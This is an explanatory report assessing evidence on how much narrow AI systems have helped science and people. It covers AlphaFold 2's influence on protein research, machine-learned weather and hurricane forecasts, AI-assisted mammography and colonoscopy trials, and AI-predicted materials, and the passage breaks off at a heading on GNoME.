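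The results on medical and commercial use are mixed. Papers building on AlphaFold 2 were almost twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, but the researchers and laboratories that adopted it had no significant increase in clinical citations. By March 2025, nearly 41,000 papers were directly linked to AlphaFold 2, and only 267 of them were clinical. Papers and researchers building on AlphaFold 2 were also 23–34% more likely to be cited in a patent, but the increase was similar for other leading methods in structural biology, so it may mean only that patents draw on up-to-date research.

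### Has AlphaFold 2 led biologists to new territory?

Sun and colleagues found that the share of new protein structures that were novel stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release. They sorted the structures in the Protein Data Bank into groups of similar proteins, and counted a new structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from its group before the previous year. The novel share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above where that trend would have put it. The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts with confidence, and among papers that cite it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI that learns from past research steered scientists towards well-studied topics, where its predictions are best.

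Mohnen and Gans measured how much of the chain AlphaFold 2 predicts with confidence for each of 530,495 proteins. They then compared changes in the number of structures that laboratories deposited for proteins with more and less of this coverage. Full coverage, compared with none, raised total deposits by 41% and deposits of further structures of already-solved proteins by 64%. It did not increase first structures of unsolved proteins, and the first structures that laboratories did produce tended to be of proteins similar to solved ones. Laboratories deposited more structures of known proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, and fewer with entirely new folds.

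The 41% figure is consistent with a level total because it compares some proteins with others, and few proteins have close to zero coverage. Total deposits differ by 14% between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins. Better electron microscopes were also making it easier to solve the structures of large proteins and proteins embedded in cell membranes, which AlphaFold 2 tends to predict less well. Mohnen and Gans argue that this improvement keeps the shift from showing in the raw numbers.

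The disagreement about novelty is harder to resolve. Sun and colleagues compare the field with a projection of its own past, so if a decline was about to level off anyway, the levelling off would look like an effect of AlphaFold 2. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with each other over the same years, which removes the influence of anything that affected all of them equally. But when they ran the same test on an imaginary release in 2016, they again found a fall in first structures, so at least part of the shift away from first structures began before AlphaFold 2. The two teams also define novelty differently, which matters because a group of similar proteins can already contain a structure while most of its members have none.

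The evidence is more consistent for researchers who use structures in other work. Sun and colleagues used software to identify papers that draw on structural knowledge, then measured the share that dealt with genes lacking an experimental structure. By 2025 that share was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. Hill and Stein reached a similar conclusion with different data and a different comparison group. AlphaFold 2 therefore seems fairly likely to have broadened biology as a whole, even if structural biologists have mostly used it to study familiar proteins in more depth.

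The protein structures researchers choose to determine also affect future AI. Systems like AlphaFold 3 need structures of proteins bound to other molecules, but a shortage of new folds could leave later systems weak on unfamiliar proteins.

### How many years did AlphaFold 2 bring forward?

RoseTTAFold, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, is an obvious candidate for the next-best route. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) published it in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* on 15 July 2021, the same day as the AlphaFold 2 paper. It was not quite as accurate as AlphaFold 2 but clearly better than every other method from the 2020 contest that they compared it with. For a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, the network took about ten minutes on a single graphics card, after a database search of an hour and a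 half. The team used it to solve four crystal structures that molecular replacement had failed to solve using the structures in the archive. Predictions from the laboratory's previous system had not been good enough to solve any of the four.

If Google DeepMind had described AlphaFold 2 at the contest and then never released it, biologists would have had a good substitute almost at once. They might not have had one so soon if DeepMind had never built AlphaFold 2, because Baek and colleagues say they were exploring ideas from DeepMind's presentation. These included feeding in the aligned sequences themselves rather than statistics calculated from them, passing information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances, and training the whole network at once to produce a finished structure. Baek and colleagues had to work out the details because DeepMind had not yet published its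 method. But they knew which ideas to try, and they knew that the problem could be solved, which helps a great deal in deciding whether to spend months on it.

The case for a short gap is that the archive and the sequence databases were public, and academic groups were already using deep learning. Those groups had also been fairly close behind in 2018. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the first AlphaFold won the hardest category of that year's contest with a combined score of 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up. One of the academic groups might have matched AlphaFold 2 by the 2022 contest or soon after.

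There are also reasons to expect a longer wait. Academic groups had made slow progress for more than twenty years, and both sudden jumps came from DeepMind. In 2020 the next-best method's typical error was still almost three times AlphaFold 2's. Baek and colleagues could not train their network directly on large proteins because their computers lacked the memory, and they thought hardware might explain part of the remaining gap. Sun and colleagues also mention protein language models, which learn from sequences alone and emerged in the same period, but without AlphaFold 2 there might have been less interest in those too. And if another company had developed such a system first, it might not have released 200 million predictions for free.

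A reasonable guess is that, without AlphaFold 2, a comparable free tool would have arrived two to five years later, between mid-2023 and mid-2026. Hill and Stein's data end in 2024, so most of the extra research they found on neglected proteins probably counts as AlphaFold 2's contribution, to the extent that its predictions caused that research. Biologists would probably have similar tools by now even without it.

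## How much have machine-learned weather forecasts improved on physics-based ones?

The accuracy of weather forecasts is easier to measure than the effects of AlphaFold 2, because anyone can compare a forecast with the actual weather within days. The best alternative to machine learning is also easier to identify. Meteorologists have made forecasts by solving equations from physics since the 1950s, and those forecasts were still improving when neural networks arrived.

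### Equations and learned patterns

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and starts from an estimate of the temperature, humidity, pressure and wind at each point. A supercomputer uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how these will change over a short interval, then repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the forecast date. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid points are 9 km apart.

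A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. ECMWF also has one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. It learned from the years 1979 to 2022 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For longer forecasts, the program feeds each prediction back in, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Because errors can build up over these steps, the developers added a second stage of training in which the network continues from its own predictions, at first for one step and eventually for twelve. Training takes about three days, and a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on a single graphics chip.

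Nothing in this procedure prevents the network from forecasting negative rain, and an earlier version of AIFS did so. It also sometimes forecast more rain from showers and thunderstorms than in total. The developers added a final layer that turns negative values into zero and calculates shower rain as a fraction of the total. This also made the rain forecasts more accurate, but the model still has no rule that makes it conserve mass or energy.

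AIFS and the IFS start from the same estimate of current conditions, which meteorologists call an analysis. According to ECMWF (2025), the analysis combines a previous short-term forecast with around 60 million observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and other instruments. The short-term forecast, which fills the gaps between observations, comes from the physics-based model. Much of the detail in ERA5 also comes from the physics-based model. Without the IFS, AIFS would have no starting point for new forecasts.

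### Why forecasters run many forecasts

The analysis is never exactly right, and small errors in it can grow into large ones. Since 1992, ECMWF has accounted for this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict a storm in a town, the estimated chance of a storm there is 20%.

Ensembles also help with blurring, a weakness of the first learned models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023). These models produced a single forecast and were trained to minimise the average squared error, which tends to make a network blur storms whose position is uncertain. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, a forecast of half a storm over both has, on average, half the squared error of a forecast that picks one. Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) and the ensemble version of AIFS, which ECMWF put into service in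 July 2025, were instead trained to produce a range of distinct possibilities.

Learned forecasts take so little computing power that ensembles can be much larger. If the model gives the right probability to an outcome with a 1-in-200 chance, that outcome will be missing from 78% of 50-member ensembles but from fewer than 1% of 1,000-member ones.

### ECMWF's comparison of its two systems

ECMWF develops both the learned AIFS and the physics-based IFS, so it has less reason than an AI company to favour the learned model. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS was more accurate than the IFS for most variables, near the ground and higher up, with errors typically 5–15% lower several days ahead. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, making them as good as IFS forecasts made half a day to a day closer to the event. AIFS was also much better at predicting where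 tropical cyclones would go, but it underestimated their strength. ECMWF's advisory committee, which represents the national weather services, noted that learned forecasts changed less from one run to the next, but also that the skill of AIFS and similar models had declined slightly over the previous year.

ECMWF's physics-based model was improving at the same time. A November 2024 upgrade improved the IFS ensemble by only several percent, but that was its largest gain from a single upgrade since 2011. Switching to a learned model improved forecasts as much as a few upgrades of that size would.

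AIFS uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physics-based IFS, according to ECMWF. That figure excludes the analysis, which the physics-based system still has to produce, so the saving for the whole operation is smaller. The IFS gives finer detail than AIFS, which has a grid spacing of 31 km. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the IFS "indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts and for interactions between the atmosphere and other parts of the Earth system.

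In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both systems. The new AIFS forecasts waves and snow cover for the first time, and ECMWF (2026) reports that its single-forecast version does better than the upgraded IFS on both. The IFS now represents sudden heavy rain better and links the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice more closely.

### Worse results for wind at weather stations

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared 50-member ensemble forecasts from the IFS and AIFS for September to November 2025. They checked forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground against measurements from 9,246 weather stations around the world. AIFS was about 4% worse than the IFS on a score that takes the whole range of an ensemble into account, and the gap was similar from one day ahead to fifteen.

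Without correction, both systems did worse at these stations than a forecast that simply assumed the next wind speed would resemble the station's last 50 observations. One likely reason is that a model predicts conditions for a whole grid square, while a station may stand in a sheltered valley or on an exposed hill. Weather services commonly use a station's recent forecast errors to correct for such differences. When Kocsis and Baran did this, both systems improved greatly and most of the gap between them disappeared, though the IFS kept a significant lead in forecasts up to about four days ahead.

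These results conflict with ECMWF's finding that AIFS forecasts wind speed near the ground better than the IFS, especially over Europe. Kocsis and Baran suggest that the IFS's finer grid may explain part of its advantage, and their stations and dates differ from those in earlier comparisons. They tested one variable over less than three months, and ECMWF has since upgraded both models. The study is still a good reason not to apply the 5–15% figure to every place and purpose, since someone who needs tomorrow's wind at a particular site may gain nothing from the learned model.

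Dacre (2026) found that learned models predict the paths of the large non-tropical storms that cross Europe and North America about as well as physics-based models do, but underestimate the storms' strength.

### Tropical cyclones

Forecasters have traditionally needed two kinds of physics-based model for tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. Winds across thousands of kilometres steer a cyclone, so global models are best at predicting its track. Its intensity (maximum wind speed) depends on processes in a small core, which regional models represent better because their grids are finer.

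Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both the track and the intensity of cyclones. It learned from global weather data and from records of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to the company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The storm records probably explain much of its advantage over AIFS on intensity. A grid spacing of about 30 km blurs the core of a cyclone, so gridded data understates the strength of storms, while the records contain the actual peak winds. The developers do not fully understand how the model predicts intensity so well from such coarse data.

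The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares its own forecasts and those of the main models with the observed storms every year. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, the first season in which NHC forecasters used AI models. The table shows the average distance between storms' predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

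| Forecast | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| NHC official forecast | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US regional hurricane model | 71.9 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 163.1 |
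| US global physics-based model | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 159.1 |

Google DeepMind's three-day Atlantic forecasts had 18% less error than the official forecast and 35% less than the best physics-based model in the table. They were about as accurate as ECMWF's two-day forecasts. That advantage was gone by day five in the Atlantic but not in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures are less reliable because they are based on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific.

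The model had no such lead in forecasting intensity. In the Atlantic it was about as accurate as the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific the official forecast was more accurate at every range, and at five days the US regional hurricane model had an average error of 12.0 knots, compared with 16.7 knots for Google DeepMind's model.

The physics-based models are a better guide to what AI added than the official forecast, because the people who wrote that forecast could consult Google DeepMind's model. The evaluators, Cangialosi and Martinez, are not entirely independent, since Google DeepMind lists them as co-authors on its paper about the model. But the NHC scores every model on the same storms by the same method, which leaves little room for favouritism.

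ECMWF has a promising way to correct AIFS's forecasts of storm intensity, which are too weak. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a small additional system to predict AIFS's errors from its forecasts. On storms from 2025, which they had kept out of the training data, AIFS underestimated maximum winds by almost 29 knots on average. The correction reduced this bias to about 2 knots and the typical error to about a third of what it had been, similar to that of Google DeepMind's model.

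### The 2026 season

Google DeepMind's lead in track forecasting grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and another co-author of the Google DeepMind paper. The model's track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, where a blend of several models did better than either.

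These figures come mostly from the Pacific. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had only ten named storms all year, and only one became a hurricane, Isaias, which struck Florida in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the main physics-based ensembles predicted a landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), NHC director Michael Brennan says the model did worse than the official forecast on the storm's strength.

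Human forecasters still add consistency, which average errors do not measure. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, Google DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors overall, but its early forecasts swung back and forth while the official forecast shifted steadily east. Local 10 explains that the NHC deliberately trades some accuracy for consistency, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes direction every six hours.

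### How long would physics-based forecasts have taken?

GraphCast, GenCast, AIFS and WeatherNext Cyclones are all narrow systems, and none of them contains a language model.

The years of progress that AI brought forward are unusually easy to estimate for cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the *Nature* paper on WeatherNext Cyclones, reports that the model gained an average of a day or more of lead time over leading operational models for storms from 2023 to 2025, and equates this with the previous decade's progress. The NHC's records suggest slightly faster progress. Cangialosi and colleagues report that Atlantic track errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75%, or two halvings, over the past couple of decades. In 2025 the official three-day error was about twice the 36-hour error, so each halving adds about a day and a half of lead time at that range.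 That makes about three days over two decades, or roughly a day and a half per decade.

Without learned models, then, cyclone track forecasts as good as today's might have arrived seven to ten years later, in the early to mid-2030s. They could have taken longer, because track forecasts in the eastern Pacific had stopped improving much in recent years. Intensity forecasts have improved less, and less consistently. Meteorologists often say that weather forecasts in general also gain a day of lead time per decade, and at that rate AIFS's improvement in rain forecasts would equal five to ten years of progress.

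Several developers share the credit for those years. Huawei, Nvidia and Google DeepMind had all published learned global models by 2023, and ECMWF's advisory committee found that AIFS performs much like several others. Google DeepMind's cyclone model is more distinctive, but ECMWF matched its intensity forecasts in tests about a year after the model's first season. If Google DeepMind had never worked on weather, a comparable cyclone model would probably have arrived one to three years later. The upper end of that range allows for Google DeepMind's influence on rivals, since AIFS's step-by-step training follows that of Google DeepMind's GraphCast.

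### From accuracy to benefit

These results all measure accuracy, not lives saved or losses avoided. Google DeepMind says its model helped the NHC predict how quickly Hurricane Melissa would strengthen before it hit Jamaica in 2025, and that this gave teams on the ground critical time to prepare. The claim is plausible, but the company does not estimate how much worse the outcome would have been with a later warning.

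A forecast is useful when it changes what someone does. Suppose a farmer can spend $1,000 to harvest early and protect a $10,000 crop from a storm. Harvesting early pays whenever the chance of a storm is above 10%. If a better model raises the forecast chance from 30% to 60%, the farmer harvests early either way and gains nothing. If it lowers the chance from 15% to 2%, the farmer saves $1,000 by waiting and accepts an expected loss of only $200. Similarly, an extra day of warning could be vital to a hospital that needs 60 hours to evacuate but worth little to a household that needs an afternoon to put up shutters.

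Trials could measure the benefit directly by sending machine-learned monsoon forecasts to farmers in randomly chosen villages and comparing their incomes with those of farmers in other villages. For storms, researchers would have to estimate what people would have done with the older forecast.

Better forecasts could save many lives, because tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, or about 14,000 a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that today's learned forecasts prevent 1% of those deaths, or 140 a year, and that physics-based forecasts would have caught up steadily over ten years. The advantage of learned forecasts would then shrink from 140 lives a year to zero, for a total of about 700 lives saved. If physics-based forecasts had instead stayed the same for ten years and then caught up all at once, the total would be about 1,400.

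## Do systems that read medical images improve care?

Researchers in Sweden have run a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening with more than 100,000 women. The trial provides some of the best evidence on whether narrow AI systems help patients.

Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women without symptoms to find cancers while they are small. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each X-ray, or mammogram. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms in Britain show signs of cancer (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*). AI could help by finding cancers that both radiologists miss. It could also make the second radiologist unnecessary for most mammograms, which would help the many countries that are short of radiologists.

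### How a classifier learns to read a mammogram

The two systems tested in the largest studies use convolutional neural networks. These networks move small grids of weights across the whole image, so they can recognise a pattern wherever it appears. The first layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German company Vara built one of these systems. The company used more than 2 million images, each labeled normal, benign or malignant. The labels came from radiologists' reports and biopsies, and the developers checked the normal ones against the women's later screenings. Radiologists also outlined areas on more than 200,000 of the images. A network that learns only from radiologists'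 opinions learns to agree with them, but one that also learns from biopsies or later scans can learn about cancers they overlooked.

The trained network gives each new examination a score between 0 and 1, and the developers choose the threshold above which it flags the examination. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false positives, in which women without cancer are called back for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds. The cancers it misses include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

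A hospital can use the scores to sort scans, sending the suspicious ones to two radiologists and the rest to one. It can also use the system as a second reader and weigh its assessment alongside a radiologist's. In procedures such as colonoscopy, the system can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran at four sites in Sweden's national screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out. A computer randomly assigned the others to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

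In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans expected at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, and at the end of each reading they switched on marks showing suspicious areas. The system also added an extra flag to about 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to call the women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 39% of the flagged women, so the low false-positive rate depended heavily on radiologists overruling the system.

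| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings.

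The trial mainly tested whether cutting so much reading would let more cancers through. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. It passed narrowly, with a plausible range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University overstated the evidence when it announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but the researchers offer those counts only as description.

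### What were the extra cancers?

The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive than the interval-cancer result because of how the researchers calculated it. They divided the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet 65 more were found in the AI group.

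Chance may explain some of the 65. Others are probably cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening, in which case AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis. The rest may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. These count as correct detections when sensitivity is calculated, but the women get treatment they did not need.

The evidence is mixed on whether the 76 extra cancers found at screening were dangerous. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers sooner, radiologists should find fewer cancers, and fewer large ones, when the same women return for their next screening.

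Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that the trial covered one part of Sweden, one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. The benefit may also depend on radiologists' experience with the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports interim results for the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The gap widened later, perhaps because the radiologists had learned when to trust the system.

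### A larger study without random assignment

The German study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and X-ray machines from five makers. It is a better guide than MASAI to how AI performs in ordinary use. However, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI, so PRAIM provides weaker evidence of AI's effects.

Vara's system tagged 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the system had tagged as normal.

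Eisemann and colleagues report 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, with slightly fewer women called back. These figures include a large statistical correction. Some radiologists used Vara's software to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the comparison group contained more of the suspicious cases. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%, and radiologists called back more women in the AI group. The correction is reasonable and the researchers tested it in several ways, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it. Vara employees were among the paper's authors.

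In both studies, AI-supported reading found more cancers without many more false alarms, but the mix of extra cancers differed. In PRAIM, detection of in situ cancers rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancers rose by only 8%, which could be due to chance. In MASAI, most of the extra cancers were invasive.

### Better diagnosis or saved labour?

Without AI, these women would still have had two radiologists, who together catch considerably more cancers than one. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* looked back at 2,041 cancers, including interval cancers. The first reader alone had caught 64% of them, and the two readers together 74%. An AI system working alone, at its more sensitive setting, also caught 64%. One might therefore expect replacing one reader with AI to preserve most of the benefit of double reading, and MASAI suggests that a well-designed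 combination does somewhat better than that.

Google's specialist mammography system compared more favourably with a single reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54% of cancers, against 44% for the first reader, with slightly more false alarms. Both figures are low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. In a simulation with AI as the second reader, total reading time fell by 32%. But when the team connected the system to 12 working clinics, the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the system needed a new threshold.

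A rough calculation for Britain compares the reading time AI could save with the deaths it could prevent. Zhang reports that about 2.1 million British women have screening each year, which prevents around 1,300 deaths. AI saved 0.92 readings per woman in MASAI, so the same method in Britain would save about 1.9 million readings a year. Radiologists in PRAIM took about 50 seconds per reading, which makes the saving roughly 27,000 hours, or the work of about 17 people reading full time. If the number of deaths prevented rose in proportion to the gain in sensitivity in MASAI, AI would prevent about 120 more a year. The estimate of deaths prevented matters far more than the time saved but is far less certain, because some of the extra cancers would have been just as treatable at the next screening, and others may never have needed treatment.

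The saved labour is well established, and so is the higher detection rate in one Swedish region, but nobody has yet shown that fewer women die as a result. A larger trial began in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. At least one radiologist will still read every scan.

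No single company deserves much of the credit, because hospitals could have used another company's system instead. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that several systems were almost equally accurate on Norwegian mammograms, and suggests that accuracy may have stopped improving. Compared with an older version, a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but not to more of the cancers diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers).

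### Cancers that nobody can see

A plateau may occur partly because many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancer, and in 69% of cases found no sign of cancer even in hindsight. If the share was the same in MASAI, better reading could have caught only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group.

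An AI score can be informative even when no specific abnormality can be identified on the scan. In the Norwegian study, about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, had received Transpara's top score. The developers intended that score for only a tenth of all scans. Hospitals could not call back a tenth of all women screened, but they could offer a better scan to those at highest risk.

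*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial whose results came out on 30 November 2026. An AI system picked 1,315 women who had normal mammograms but a high predicted risk, and the researchers offered MRI to some of them at random. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had an interval cancer, a large invasive tumour, or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI. If the groups were of equal size, that is about 17 women compared with 3.

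This is a large effect, but AI had picked the women in both groups, so the trial measured the benefit of the MRI scan. To judge what the AI system contributed, we need to know how well hospitals could have chosen women without it. The researchers compare their result with an earlier trial, DENSE, which offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the new trial and 4.1 in DENSE. The trials differed in other ways, but a gap of that size suggests AI is much better than breast density at finding the women who need MRI.

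### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where randomised trials provide the strongest evidence that AI helps. But a higher detection rate does not by itself show that fewer patients develop cancer, since many adenomas would never have become cancerous.

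Doctors who get used to AI help may become worse without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The Decoder reports that 19 experienced doctors performed these 1,443 examinations, and that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, and reports that the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

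The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes between the periods could have contributed to the fall. It also covered only one AI system. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. We would also expect this pattern from chance, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period has often been a little lucky, and its rate will tend to fall in the next. A real loss of skill seems likely enough to justify regular practice without AI, but its size is very uncertain.

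Loss of skill could also make AI look better than it is. When the same doctors work in both arms of a trial, as in MASAI, using AI on some days might weaken their unaided reading on others. The MASAI figures work out to about 5.1 cancers found per 1,000 women by standard reading among the first 80,000 women in the trial, and roughly 4.5 among the rest. That drop could easily be due to chance, but the trial cannot rule out a small loss of skill.

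### Many devices, few trials

Breast screening is unusual in having this much evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices authorised for sale had 1,614 entries as of 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every device authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three had a study that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

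One reason is that most devices reach the market through a route for products similar to existing ones (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Lunde's search may have missed trials whose records do not name the device, and some devices do modest jobs, such as measuring an organ, and hardly need a study of their effect on deaths. Even so, the number of authorised devices is clearly a very poor measure of how much patients have gained.

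### Could general models do the same work?

The results above all came from narrow systems, although general models can also take images as input. Transpara and Vara's system learned from mammograms and do little else. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, found randomised evidence of higher cancer detection for only one AI system in one country, Transpara in Sweden.

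A general model that does well on a set of test images might still be useless for screening, because so few of the women screened have cancer. Suppose two systems each catch 80% of cancers, but one correctly clears 98.5% of healthy women and the other 90%. On a test in which half the images show cancer, they would get similar scores of 89% and 85%. Among 1,000 women of whom six have cancer, both would find about five of the cancers, but the first would raise 15 false alarms and the second 99. A fair comparison would give general models, specialist systems and radiologists the same unselected scans and then follow the women for at least two years. Today's specialist systems are similar in accuracy, which suggests that a general model could improve on them only slightly using the mammogram alone. It might gain more by combining the image with a patient's history and earlier test results.

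General models may be starting to enter medical devices, but the terms used to describe them make this hard to judge. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) mentions chest X-ray software based on a "foundation model", a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Such a model is general if it learned from text and images of every kind, but not if it learned only from X-rays. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for advice on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before they go on sale, and how to monitor them afterwards.

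## Has AI found useful new materials?

Most of the new crystals that AI systems have predicted remain unchecked, because nobody has tried to make them. Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystals in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023). They are inorganic solids, a broad group that includes the working parts of batteries, computer chips and solar panels.

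### From prediction to product

A predicted crystal has to pass through several steps to become a product. Researchers first calculate that it should be stable. A laboratory then has to make it and confirm that the atoms in the sample have the predicted arrangement. Next, someone must measure a useful property, such as how well the crystal conducts lithium ions. Finally, a company must be able to manufacture it at a price customers will pay.

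A compound's stability depends on what else its elements could form. Researchers usually estimate it by using density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics, to calculate the energy each compound releases when it forms. If a compound AB releases 115 units of energy per atom and an equal mixture of A₂B and AB₂ would release 110, AB counts as stable. If AB released only 100, it would tend to break down into the other two. The lowest energies that any combination of compounds can reach form the convex hull, and stable compounds lie on it. The calculation can go wrong if it omits a competing compound. It also applies at absolute zero, while laboratories make most of these crystals in furnaces.

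### How GNoME found its candidates

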